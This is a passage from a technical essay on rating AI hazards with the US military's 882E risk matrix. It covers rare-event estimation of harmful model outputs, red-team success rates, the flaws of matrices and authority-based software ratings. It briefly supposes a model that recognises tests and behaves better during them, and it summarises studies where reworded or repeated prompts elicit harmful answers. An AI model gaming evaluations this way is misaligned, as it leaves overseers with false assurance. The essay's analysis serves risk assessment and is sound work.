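In the experiments, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, and the researchers report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. They also tested it on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), using 20 leading questions for each. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviour.

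But direct sampling can only check the estimates for rates down to about one in 10,000. With 10,000 direct samples and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The method can produce estimates far below one in a million, but this experiment cannot confirm them.

The unsafe version can also seldom produce a kind of failure that the original model has, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes as under-coverage. The few samples of that failure then get enormous weights, and the estimate becomes erratic or breaks down. A tester could see many harmful answers and still miss the ones that matter for the original model.

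*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model without needing a second one. It starts many answers and periodically shifts the sampling effort towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in failure. The paper reports better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. Both methods read or change the model's internal state, so an outside assessor with only API access could not use them without modification.

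Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt other methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. Their experiments, according to Angell and colleagues, measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they test the mathematics more than safety. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses the more practical question of how to choose which prompts to sample more deeply on a fixed budget.

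Small samples often produce an estimated failure rate of exactly zero. On a logarithmic scale, that estimate has infinite error if the true rate is even slightly above zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that stays finite in this case and lets the tester penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Testers should never assign a hazard level F (Eliminated) in a hazard log on the basis of zero observed failures.

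#### Forecasting from a smaller test

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast what would happen with many more prompts than they had tested. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used a language model to generate 100,000 prompts designed to get instructions for making it. They estimated each prompt's elicitation probability $p$ on versions of Anthropic's Claude models and converted it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$.

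Among the riskiest prompts, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. Using 100 to 1,000 test prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical model. The method underestimated the risk, which gives false reassurance, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

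The same researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure across up to 500,000 prompts, which is closer to the kind of probability used in the matrix. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Levels B and C on 882E's example scale each span only a factor of ten, so an error that large could move a rating by one or two letters. It matters less within level D, which runs from one in a million to one in 1,000.

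These forecasts mostly concerned the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance, because calculating that takes little computation. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the results understate how often it would reveal something useful. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

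### When the test differs from real use

Every method so far estimates failures for a given set of prompts, or for more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small public trial, but warn that people may start using a model in new ways once they learn what it can do.

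Small changes in wording can affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% when the question was reworded as "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so it overstates the typical change, but a test that contained only the original question would have missed the problem.

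Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) say in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* that a good risk metric should not change unless the system does, and should not depend on who measures it. A failure rate from a few hundred prompts does not meet that standard if another team could word the same requests differently and get a rate thousands of times higher. A large random sample from real use would help, because it would include the different wordings in proportion to how often people use them.

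Angell and colleagues also tested whether results from some prompts could predict the worst risk among others. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment, and the predictions were accurate. But because each request had 25 versions, nearly every request appeared in both sets. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict results for new wordings, but it is weaker evidence that the method works for new subjects.

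Attackers pose a different problem because they choose each prompt after seeing the last answer. If a prompt works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, and someone who finds a better wording can share it with thousands of others. The failure rate among ordinary users gives little indication of how often attackers will succeed. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt.

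Updates also make old test results less relevant. The 3 million clean trials apply to one version of the model with particular instructions, filters and tools. Changing any of these could alter the failure rate, so the tester cannot simply pool trials of the old and new versions. A developer may have good reasons to think a change is harmless, but those reasons are part of the evidence for the rating and belong in the hazard log.

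Trials without harm are misleading if a model can recognise a test and behaves better during it. More trials would only make the tester more confident about how the model behaves in tests. Importance sampling has the same problem, since it also estimates behaviour on the test prompts. The tester would need prompts that the model cannot distinguish from real ones, or evidence from real use.

### Where estimates come from

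#### Red-team success rates

A red team's success rate is the share of its attempts that provoke harmful output. This is useful evidence about $p(x)$ for hostile prompts, but it doesn't measure how often people send them. Suppose 2% of attacks work. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, the model fails in one conversation in 5 million, which is level E under 882E's example numbers. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, it fails in one in 50,000, which is level D.

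A red team's success rate also depends on the team's skill and patience. A low rate might mean that the model is robust or that the team tried the wrong attacks. A successful attack produces a bad output, which may not lead to harm. Someone who obtains instructions for making a poison may lack the materials or may never have intended to use it.

#### Usage monitoring

Monitoring covers real prompts and gives the developer a true count of conversations. A service with a billion conversations a week has about 3 million every half hour, so there are plenty to examine, but finding the failures among them is hard. If staff read 10,000 random conversations a week and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 a week.

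An automated classifier can scan every conversation, but false alarms become a problem. At one false alarm per 10,000 conversations, it would flag 100,000 harmless conversations a week. Even if it also caught all 500 harmful ones, only about one flag in 200 would be correct.

Monitoring also stops at the end of the conversation. The chatbot's developer can see a wrong dose but usually not whether the patient took it. And developers cannot monitor copies of open models that people run on their own computers.

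Despite these gaps, monitoring is the best protection against differences between tests and real use. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real prompts as they arrive and using it to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. The developer could then act before the first serious failure, although the forecast would depend on recognising which answers are harmful.

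#### Incident reports

Incident reports describe harm that someone says happened, which tests of model output cannot do. But a public incident database does not record how many conversations caused no harm, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without usage figures from the developers.

Many victims never file a report, often because they do not know that an AI system was involved. If one injured person in 1,000 traces the injury to the chatbot and reports it, the service's 500 injuries a week would produce one report every two weeks. News coverage can also increase reports sharply while the true rate stays the same. Reports are therefore better for discovering hazards and setting a minimum rate of harm than for choosing between level C and level D.

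#### Expert judgement

When there are no useful counts, assessors rely on judgement, as Khlaaf and colleagues did for Codex. Experts can consider factors that no test measures, such as how hard it is to turn written instructions into a weapon. Structured questioning can expose disagreement among experts and reduce some biases, but it cannot supply missing data.

Experts' estimates also need an exposure base. The Delphi study's probabilities of catastrophe, for example, cover the whole world over about five years, so they cannot go straight into the hazard log for one company's product, which may account for little or none of that exposure.

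#### Combining the sources

An assessor can combine monitoring, red-teaming and expert judgment because each helps estimate a different step leading to harm. Suppose the assessor estimates from monitoring that one conversation in 20,000 is an attempt to obtain dangerous instructions, from red-teaming that 2% of attempts succeed, and from expert judgment that one success in 100 leads to an injury. The estimated injury rate is then one in 100 million conversations, or about ten injuries a week for a service that handles a billion conversations a week.

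If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from one injury every two years to 10,000 injuries a week. Even if the rate is measured per conversation, the rating could be E or D. The three errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction if they are independent, but they may not be. For example, a new attack that spreads online would increase both the number of attempts and their success rate. The assessor should therefore record the range and the three estimates behind it, so that whoever accepts the risk can see which estimate most needs better evidence.

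## Combining severity and frequency into one index

An assessor chooses a severity category and a probability level, then looks up the pair in a table rather than multiplying them. A 2C hazard, for example, is Serious because the Department of Defense assigned that rating to that combination.

Multiplying the severity and frequency ratings would be meaningless because both scales are ordinal, which means they rank classes without measuring the distance between them. Category 1 is worse than Category 2, but the numerals don't show whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that such scales only support comparisons. Addition needs equal steps, as on a thermometer, and multiplication also needs a true zero, as with weights or probabilities.

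Many other schemes do arithmetic on the scores anyway. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method, analysts score severity from 1 to 10 and multiply it by scores for other factors, including how easily someone would detect the failure. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, shows that the ranking can depend on how the scores are combined. He scores two imaginary bioterrorism agents from 1 to 6 on three factors. Agent A gets 3, 3 and 6, and agent B gets 4, 4 and 4. Adding the scores gives 12 for both. Multiplying them gives 54 for A and 64 for B, so B looks worse (the article misprints the 54 as 36). If the scores are grouped into low, medium and high, A looks worse, because it has two mediums and a high while B has three mediums.

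The lookup table in 882E avoids this mistake, but it still contains judgements about how much extra severity offsets a lower probability. Readers can check these judgements using the example numbers in the standard.

### The numbers behind the letters

Appendix A of 882E gives a numerical band for each probability level.

| Level | Probability of a mishap during the stated exposure |
|---|---|
| A Frequent | 0.1 or more |
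| B Probable | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
| C Occasional | 0.001 to under 0.01 |
| D Remote | 0.000001 to under 0.001 |
| E Improbable | Under 0.000001 |

The Department of Defense offers these bands as guidance, in a non-mandatory appendix to the standard. Level D is much wider than B or C.

Dollars and probabilities are real quantities, so they can meaningfully be multiplied. The next table shows the range of expected losses that each code covers, calculated by multiplying the probability bands by the monetary thresholds for severity and assuming at most one mishap in the exposure period.

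| Severity | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million and up (High) | $100,000 and up (High) | $10,000 and up (High) | $10 and up (Serious) | Any amount (Medium) |
| 2 | $100,000 to $10 million (High) | $10,000 to $1 million (High) | $1,000 to $100,000 (Serious) | $1 to $10,000 (Medium) | Under $10 (Medium) |
| 3 | $10,000 to $1 million (Serious) | $1,000 to $100,000 (Serious) | $100 to $10,000 (Medium) | $0.10 to $1,000 (Medium) | Under $1 (Medium) |
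| 4 | Under $100,000 (Medium) | Under $10,000 (Medium) | Under $1,000 (Low) | Under $100 (Low) | Under $0.10 (Low) |

The ranges overlap so much that a hazard with an expected loss of $500 could fall in any of the four severity categories and any of the three risk levels below High.

### Random mishaps, random losses

The usual mathematical model behind such a grid is the compound Poisson process. Mishaps happen at random times, at an average rate $\lambda$, and each one causes a random loss $L$. Over a period $t$,

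$$\text{expected loss} = \lambda t \cdot E[L], \qquad P(\text{at least one mishap}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

In his memoir *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, Hegna (2019) treats this as the model behind the military standard's hardware ratings. Hegna is a retired safety engineer who criticizes the standard, and he describes the book as non-scholarly advocacy, but the mathematics he uses here is conventional.

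On this reading, the probability level is a rough estimate of $\lambda$ and the severity category is a rough estimate of $L$. Level A cannot separate common mishaps from very common ones because, under the formula, the probability of at least one mishap is already 63% when the assessor expects one in the period, and it can never pass 100%.

The severity category has to represent a range of possible losses. Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's invoices has a 0.05 chance of making a serious error in a year. Of every 100 such errors, 99 cost $10,000 and one costs $50 million. An assessor could defend four different risk codes for this hazard.

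| What the assessor rates | Loss | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The typical error | $10,000 | 0.0495 | 4B Medium |
| The average error | $509,900 | 0.05 | 3B Serious |
| The worst error, at its own probability | $50 million | 0.0005 | 1D Serious |
| The worst error, at the probability of any error | $50 million | 0.05 | 1B High |

The expected loss is about $25,500 a year whichever code the assessor picks. 882E refers to what a mishap "could result in", which suggests using the worst error, but it doesn't specify which probability to pair with that error.

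The model also assumes that one mishap does not make another more likely. That is often reasonable for trucks, but an AI update can introduce the same flaw into every conversation on the same day. The average yearly loss might be no higher than the model predicts, but a disastrous year would be much more likely.

### When a smaller risk gets a higher rating

The best-known critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox named the earlier edition 882C among the standards that had encouraged organisations to adopt risk matrices. He found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

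This last error, called rank reversal, is easy to produce with 882E's own numbers.

| | Hazard X | Hazard Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $1 million | $9 million |
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Code | 2B | 2C |
| Risk level | High | Serious |
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $81,000 |

Hazard X is at the bottom of both its bands, since Category 2 starts at $1 million and level B starts at 0.01. Hazard Y is near the top of Category 2 and of level C. Hazard Y's expected loss is eight times as large as Hazard X's, but a less senior official can accept the risk.

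The Department of Defense does not claim to rank hazards by expected loss, and there are good reasons not to rank them that way. The matrix rates a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million as Serious (1D) and a 0.009 chance of losing $90,000 as Low (4C), although the expected losses are $10 and $810 respectively. An official could reasonably want that order, because a programme can absorb a $90,000 loss more easily than a $10 million one. But no plausible attitude to risk justifies the order of X and Y, because Y is nine times as costly and almost as likely.

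Krisper repeats an example from earlier work by Cox to show the problem with having no upper limit on level A, Frequent. One vehicle spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills are Frequent under 882C. The one-ounce spill is Negligible, so it is rated Medium, while the ten-pound spill is at least Marginal, so it is rated High. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. An assessor could fix this by treating a week's leakage as one mishap, the same choice that decided the severity of the airline's refund errors.

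Matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Cox warned that they can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse-than-random decisions. For example, a two-by-two matrix might score probability and severity from 0 to 1 and rate a hazard Low if both are below 0.5, High if both are above, and Medium otherwise. If the two scores for every hazard add up to 0.75, every Low hazard is a bigger risk than every Medium one. A hazard with probability 0.35 and severity 0.40 is Low, with a product of 0.14, while one with probability 0.10 and severity 0.65 is Medium, with a product of 0.065. A manager who dealt with the Medium hazards first would therefore address the smaller risks first.

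Rozell says this pattern is common in assessments of terrorism. A hazard log for an AI model is likely to follow it too, with many small errors and a few possible disasters, though the relationship between severity and frequency will probably be less neat.

### What a matrix must do to avoid gross errors

Cox also worked out some minimum conditions for a matrix. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proofs, sets out three:

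- Weak consistency: every risk in the top level is larger than every risk in the bottom level.
- Betweenness: a small rise in probability and severity cannot move a hazard straight from the bottom level to the top.
- Consistent colouring: cells that cover similar amounts of risk have the same level, at least at the two extremes.

Under weak consistency, a top-level cell cannot share an edge with a bottom-level cell. A curve through all the points with the same expected loss slopes downwards, because a less probable mishap must be more severe to match a more probable one. Where such a curve crosses the edge between two cells, part of the lower-rated cell lies above the curve and part of the higher-rated cell lies below it. Some hazards in the lower-rated cell therefore have a higher expected loss than some in the higher-rated cell. A weakly consistent matrix needs at least three rating levels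 to separate the top level from the bottom.

The same geometric argument applies to any two neighbouring cells with different risk levels, so every risk matrix ranks some pairs of hazards in the wrong order. A better design can make these errors fewer or smaller but cannot eliminate them.

Measured by monetary loss, 882E passes the first two tests. Its smallest High risk has an expected loss of $10,000, and every Low risk is below $1,000. The Category 3 row separates the two levels because it has no High or Low cells. But every other pair of levels overlaps. A $90,000 loss with a probability of 0.9 is Medium (4A), yet its expected loss of $81,000 is larger than that of the smallest High risk and eight times that of hazard X.

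Consistent colouring is harder to judge. Cox showed that a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix can meet all three conditions with only one pattern of three colours. Krisper notes that this result is for linear scales, so it doesn't apply directly to 882E, whose bands mostly widen by factors of ten or more.

Cox's objection about spending is more serious in practice than most individual reversals. A control that cuts the probability of a Critical mishap from 0.0009 to 0.000002, a factor of 450, leaves the code at 2D. Another that cuts the probability from 0.01 to 0.009 lowers the code from 2B to 2C, so a manager who wants lower ratings has a reason to fund the second control.

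Even an accurate ranking would not always identify the best set of controls. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list can fail to get the most benefit from a budget when the benefits of different controls are correlated. For example, two filters that rely on the same classifier tend to fail together. A developer who can afford two controls may do better with one filter and an unrelated measure, even if the second filter would rank higher than that measure on its own.

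### How the choice of scale changes the ranking

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined how the oil and gas industry uses risk matrices. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) published a summary of their work in 2014. The three researchers searched SPE's library and selected 30 papers that demonstrated risk matrices and recommended them as good practice. Most of these papers coloured the cells inconsistently, so some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

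Five of the 30 papers used scores that fall as risk rises, and the rest used scores that rise with it. The choice can change the order of priorities, even though it should be only a matter of taste. For example, suppose one hazard has the highest severity and the lowest probability on five-point scales, and another is in the middle on both. If 5 is worst, their products are 5 and 9, so the second hazard ranks as worse. If 1 is worst, the products are still 5 and 9, but the lower score is now worse, so the first hazard does. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that Bratvold asked whether such a technique would "withstand scrutiny in a court of law".

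The three researchers also varied the width of the categories. This changed the ranking in most tests, sometimes a lot after only a small adjustment. They found no established rules for setting the widths, and many practitioners just use the ranges in their company's manual.

The direction of the scores doesn't affect 882E, because relabelling the rows of a lookup table leaves every cell's risk level unchanged. Moving the boundaries between bands, however, can change how hazards rank. In the informal example from Khlaaf's 2023 paper, "Occasional" runs from 0.001 to 0.1. With that band, hazards X and Y would both be 2C, and the reversal would become a tie. Neither AI version fixes any bands, so assessors could choose them after seeing the estimates.

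### Uncertainty wider than a cell

An engineer with years of repair records might know how often a ramp fails to within a factor of two. Estimates for AI models can be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. If the best estimate for a fatal mishap is 1 in 100,000 and the true probability could be 100 times higher or lower, the range runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. That covers levels E and D and just reaches C, so the risk could be 1E (Medium), 1D (Serious) or 1C (High). Under the 2012 rules, a different authority accepts the risk at each of those levels.

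A rating of 1D does not show how uncertain the assessor is. Krisper points out that a single class cannot record an uncertainty that spans several classes, or one that is much narrower than the class.

The code also hides how much the high end of the range matters. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 3,000. Level D is so wide that an assessor who used the middle estimate and one who used the average would both write 1D, even though their expected numbers of mishaps would differ by a factor of about 34.

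### Splitting one hazard into many

The rating also depends on how finely the team divides its hazards. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.02 chance per year of leaking confidential data, and a leak would cost $5 million. The team could log this as one hazard, divide it equally into ten hazards, one for each type of customer, or divide it into a hundred, one for each combination of customer type and language.

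| Entries in the log | Probability of each | Code | Who accepts each risk under the 2012 military rules | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2B High | Component Acquisition Executive | $100,000 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2C Serious | Program Executive Office | $100,000 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 2D Medium | Program Manager | $100,000 |

The chatbot is no safer in the last row of the table than in the first, but in the last row a Program Manager could accept each of the 100 risks separately, without the users' formal agreement.

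The UK Ministry of Defence guidance *Safety Risk Matrices* calls this "accident splitting". It notes that no single level of detail is correct for the entries, and that a matrix does not show the total risk because it treats hazards one at a time. The effect is limited under 882E's example numbers because Level D is wide enough that most hazards already in it would stay there after a tenfold split.

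Splitting a hazard need not be dishonest. Narrow hazards are easier to investigate and fix, and the broad Codex entry for biased code was hard to rate because it covered every use. But a truck has a parts list and a ramp can fall in only so many ways, while a general-purpose model has no obvious point at which to stop splitting. Khlaaf's lists allow 36,176 combinations for a single application. If a Catastrophic hazard with a probability of 0.02 were spread evenly over all of them, each would have a probability of about 0.00000055. The code would go from 1B to 1E, and the risk level from High to Medium, only because the team had split the hazard so thoroughly. No real hazard would spread so evenly, but every split pushes the ratings toward lower risk.

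### What matrices do well

Risk matrices are quick to use, and non-specialists can read them. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends them early in a project as a coarse sift, and later to decide which level of management should review each issue. It warns against using them to judge whether a system meets a numerical safety target, or as the only method for complex or high-consequence issues. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, adds that the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating.

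Risk matrices are also easy to audit. An outsider can compare a hazard log with the matrix and see within minutes whether the right person signed off on each risk. A computer simulation that depends on dozens of assumptions is much harder to audit.

The strongest argument for the military matrix is that each code leads to a named decision-maker, which is useful even when the code measures risk poorly. Hazard Y should probably rank above hazard X, but a senior official must still review it, and the soldiers' command must agree. The AI versions keep the table but lose most of this benefit because neither names an official who must decide.

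Talbot also argues that critics often choose badly designed matrices and vaguely worded risks, which would defeat any method. He has a point about vague risks, but hazards X and Y are stated exactly, and the Department of Defense's own matrix reverses their order.

Critics disagree about whether to keep using risk matrices. Cox concluded that people should use them with caution and explain the judgements embedded in them. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the oil industry's matrices, recommends replacing them because the problems are inherent in their structure. Rozell prefers a very simple numerical estimate, or openly informal expert judgement, to a matrix that looks objective. Rozell's advice is good where numbers exist. Where they don't, informal judgement does not hide its basis, but an organisation would need a separate rule for who must approve the risk.

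### Repairing the matrix

One repair is to make every band the same width on a logarithmic scale. The International Maritime Organization's example matrix scores frequency from 1 to 7 and severity from 1 to 4, then adds the scores. Adding is legitimate here because the scores stand for logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\log(p \times L) = \log p + \log L$$

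If each band covers a factor of ten, the expected losses within a cell vary by up to a factor of 100. A hazard can still outrank a larger one if their totals differ by one, but the larger risk will be less than ten times as big. If the totals differ by two or more, the order is always right. These bands would still rank hazards X and Y, whose expected losses differ by a factor of eight, in the wrong order, but they would prevent much worse reversals. To adopt them, the Department of Defense would have to divide level D into three and extend Category 1 upwards in steps. It would also need bands below one in a million, since level E has no lower limit.

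The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes another form of logarithmic matrix, in which the cells get bigger as the risk increases. The UK government used this shape in its 2020 National Risk Register.

Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, recommends starting from an explicit model of risk and carefully mapping the severity and likelihood levels to it. This would expose oddities such as the 1,000-fold range of probabilities in level D, but it cannot remove every reversal between neighbouring cells, because the slope of the equal-risk curve causes some in any grid.

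A second repair is to record a range of codes instead of one. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests showing uncertain risks with error bars, which it says can help senior managers understand them. Error bars don't determine who accepts the risk, however. A simple rule would be to send the risk to the official responsible for the highest level in the range. A hazard rated 1E to 1C would then go to the official who accepts High risks until someone narrowed the range, which would give the team a reason to collect better evidence. This should not overload senior officials with minor hazards, because a Negligible hazard never rises above Medium and a Marginal one never rises above Serious, however uncertain the probability.

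Neither repair prevents splitting. For that, the team has to add up the risks. If hazard $i$ has rate $\lambda_i$ and average loss $\mu_i$, the total expected loss per unit of time is

$$h = \sum_i \lambda_i \mu_i$$

The chatbot's total expected loss is $100,000 a year whether the log has one entry or 100. If the organisation sets a threshold for the total as well as for each hazard, nobody can get a risk approved at a lower level by splitting it into smaller entries. Expected losses can be added even if the hazards aren't independent, but the team must avoid counting the same loss twice.

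A sum also needs a common unit. Adding leaked records to deaths would again require deciding how many leaked records equal one death, so separate totals for deaths, money and other kinds of harm would be better. A total also gives little information about the worst case. A certain loss of $100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected loss, so the severity category should still appear beside the sum.

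Each hazard in the sum needs a rate. Hegna's main complaint about 882E is that it provides none for software, which it assesses on a different scale from hardware. A team therefore cannot add hardware and software risks, or say which is larger, even when both could cause the same accident.

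## Rating software by its authority instead of its failure rate

882E doesn't use failure rates for software because the Department of Defense doubts that anyone can determine them. The standard calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out historical data as a basis. Software is usually written for one application, so it lacks the failure records that a hardware part, such as a seal, builds up across a fleet. Software risk assessment therefore "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability." Section 4.4 replaces probability with authority, meaning how much the software controls and whether anyone could step in if it went wrong.

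### From control category to level of rigor

Engineers first identify the software functions that could contribute to a mishap. They then assign each function, rather than the whole program, to one of five software control categories.

| Category | What the software does | What stands between a fault and a mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls safety-significant hardware | No planned way to detect the fault and intervene safely |
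| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | Independent safety mechanisms with time to work or, for a display, the operator's immediate action |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions | Several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
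| 4 Influential | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions | The operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | Nothing needed |

A second table crosses the control category with the severity category from the ordinary risk matrix. Each cell contains a software criticality index.

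| Control category | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, which is the depth of analysis and testing the function must receive. It also sets the risk level recorded in the hazard log if the team skips any of that work.

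| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function does not affect safety | Not safety |

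The Department of Defense states that the criticality matrix is "not an assessment of risk", although it looks like the risk matrix. The index shows only how thoroughly the team must examine a function, so a function with index 1 may be excellent or full of bugs.

Suppose a contractor runs out of time before analysing the code of an index 1 function. The Program Manager must either pay for the analysis or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept a High risk. Under the 2012 rules that person was the Component Acquisition Executive, and the users had to agree. The rules therefore set what happens when evidence is missing. In the severity-by-probability matrix, an assessor who knows nothing about the failure rate still has to pick a probability letter, and can pick one that makes the risk look low.

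If the team completes all the work and finds a defect, an optional appendix offers example criteria for rating it. For a defect that could contribute to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, the assessor counts the independent interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action) or human actions that would still prevent the mishap. The risk is High with none left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. This avoids estimating a failure rate, but it counts a tired operator the same as a mechanical stop. The criteria also fit poorly with the main matrix, because a defect that leads directly to a Negligible mishap is rated Serious, while a Negligible hardware hazard is never rated above Medium.

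### One model in four jobs

The 2022 analysis of Codex and Khlaaf's 2023 revision both rated software with the severity-by-probability matrix instead of the one based on authority. Codex's buggy code was rated 2B, which meant stopping operations. Copilot only suggests code and a programmer decides whether to keep it, so its authority resembles category 4. With Critical severity, that gives index 4, which requires only safety testing. Unlike the 2B rating, the index does not determine whether to run the service, but a developer would still draw very different conclusions from the two results.

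*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the five categories as relevant to AI and autonomy software. To apply them to a general-purpose model, suppose a town's waterworks uses a language model to help manage its chlorine supply. A bad enough dosing error could kill people, so the severity is Catastrophic whatever job the model has.

| The model's job | Control category | Index |
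|---|---|---|
| It recommends a dose, and an operator decides with the help of separate instruments | 4 | 3 |
| It prepares a dosing command that an operator must confirm, with several independent safeguards against a wrong dose | 3 | 2 |
| It sets the dose itself, and an independent sensor can close the valve in time | 2 | 1 |
| It sets the dose itself, and nobody can intervene in time | 1 | 1 |

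The model's weights are the same in every row, but the required checks increase with its authority. As an adviser, the model needs analysis of its requirements and architecture, plus in-depth testing. As an agent that acts when no one can intervene, it also needs analysis of its design and code. Rating by authority suits a general-purpose model well because the waterworks knows what authority it has given the model, even if it does not know how often the model fails.

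The sensor in the third row makes the plant safer, and under the appendix's criteria it could lower the risk of a known defect from High to Serious. But it does not change the index, so the team has to do the same amount of analysis with or without it.

The adviser's index of 3 is open to dispute. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, which the Department of Defense defines as involving only Marginal or Negligible harm. Advice that could kill people is "safety-critical", which suggests category 3 and index 2. But category 3 also requires several independent safeguards, so an adviser at a waterworks without them would fit neither category. If the operator has to act immediately on the adviser's output, the adviser is in category 2 and gets index 1. A strict reader would never use the cell that combines category 4 with Catastrophic severity, although the matrix assigns it an index.

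The confirmation step in the second row can also be weak. For category 3, the Department of Defense assumes that there are redundant sources of safety-significant information. An operator who sees only the model's summary of the water tests has no redundant source, so confirming the command adds little. Confirmation also adds little if the model sends so many requests that the operator approves them without reading them.

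### Agents that control no hardware

Categories 1 to 3 mostly concern control over hardware, and an AI agent that pays a company's invoices controls no hardware. On a literal reading, it belongs in category 5, which requires no safety work. But if the agent sent $50 million to the wrong account, the loss would be large enough to count as Catastrophic, at least if the assessor treats lost money as lost property.

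The simplest repair is to replace "hardware" with any system in which an action could cause a mishap, including bank accounts, databases and other software. Several other terms need attention as well:

- **Intervention.** Someone can often undo a digital action. Restoring a deleted file from a backup may prevent any lasting harm, but recalling leaked medical records is impossible. The test should be whether someone can block or reverse the action before the harm occurs.
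- **Independence.** Copies of one model tend to fail together, so the wording should require a check that does not share the agent's model or its sources of information.
- **Complexity.** The notes to the table associate category 1 with interacting parallel processors and category 2 with no parallel processing. Large models routinely run on many processors at once, so a literal reader could put almost any model that controls something in category 1.
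- **Function.** The method needs a list of functions to categorise. An airline assistant with three tools has one. A coding agent with access to a command line does not, so its category should follow from the most dangerous action its permissions allow.

Approval is also harder to define for a coding agent. If a person lets the agent write a script that later deletes files on a schedule, the person has approved the script but not each deletion. Those deletions may be category 1 even though the agent asked for permission at the start.

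New wording would not help with hazards in which the information itself is dangerous. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison has no authority over anything, and the person who asks does not want to prevent the mishap. The chatbot would be rated as an adviser and so need less analysis than an agent running a pump, though it might contribute to far more deaths. Such misuse needs a rating based on what the model can help the user do rather than on what it controls.

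### What US defence engineers have changed

#### The Navy

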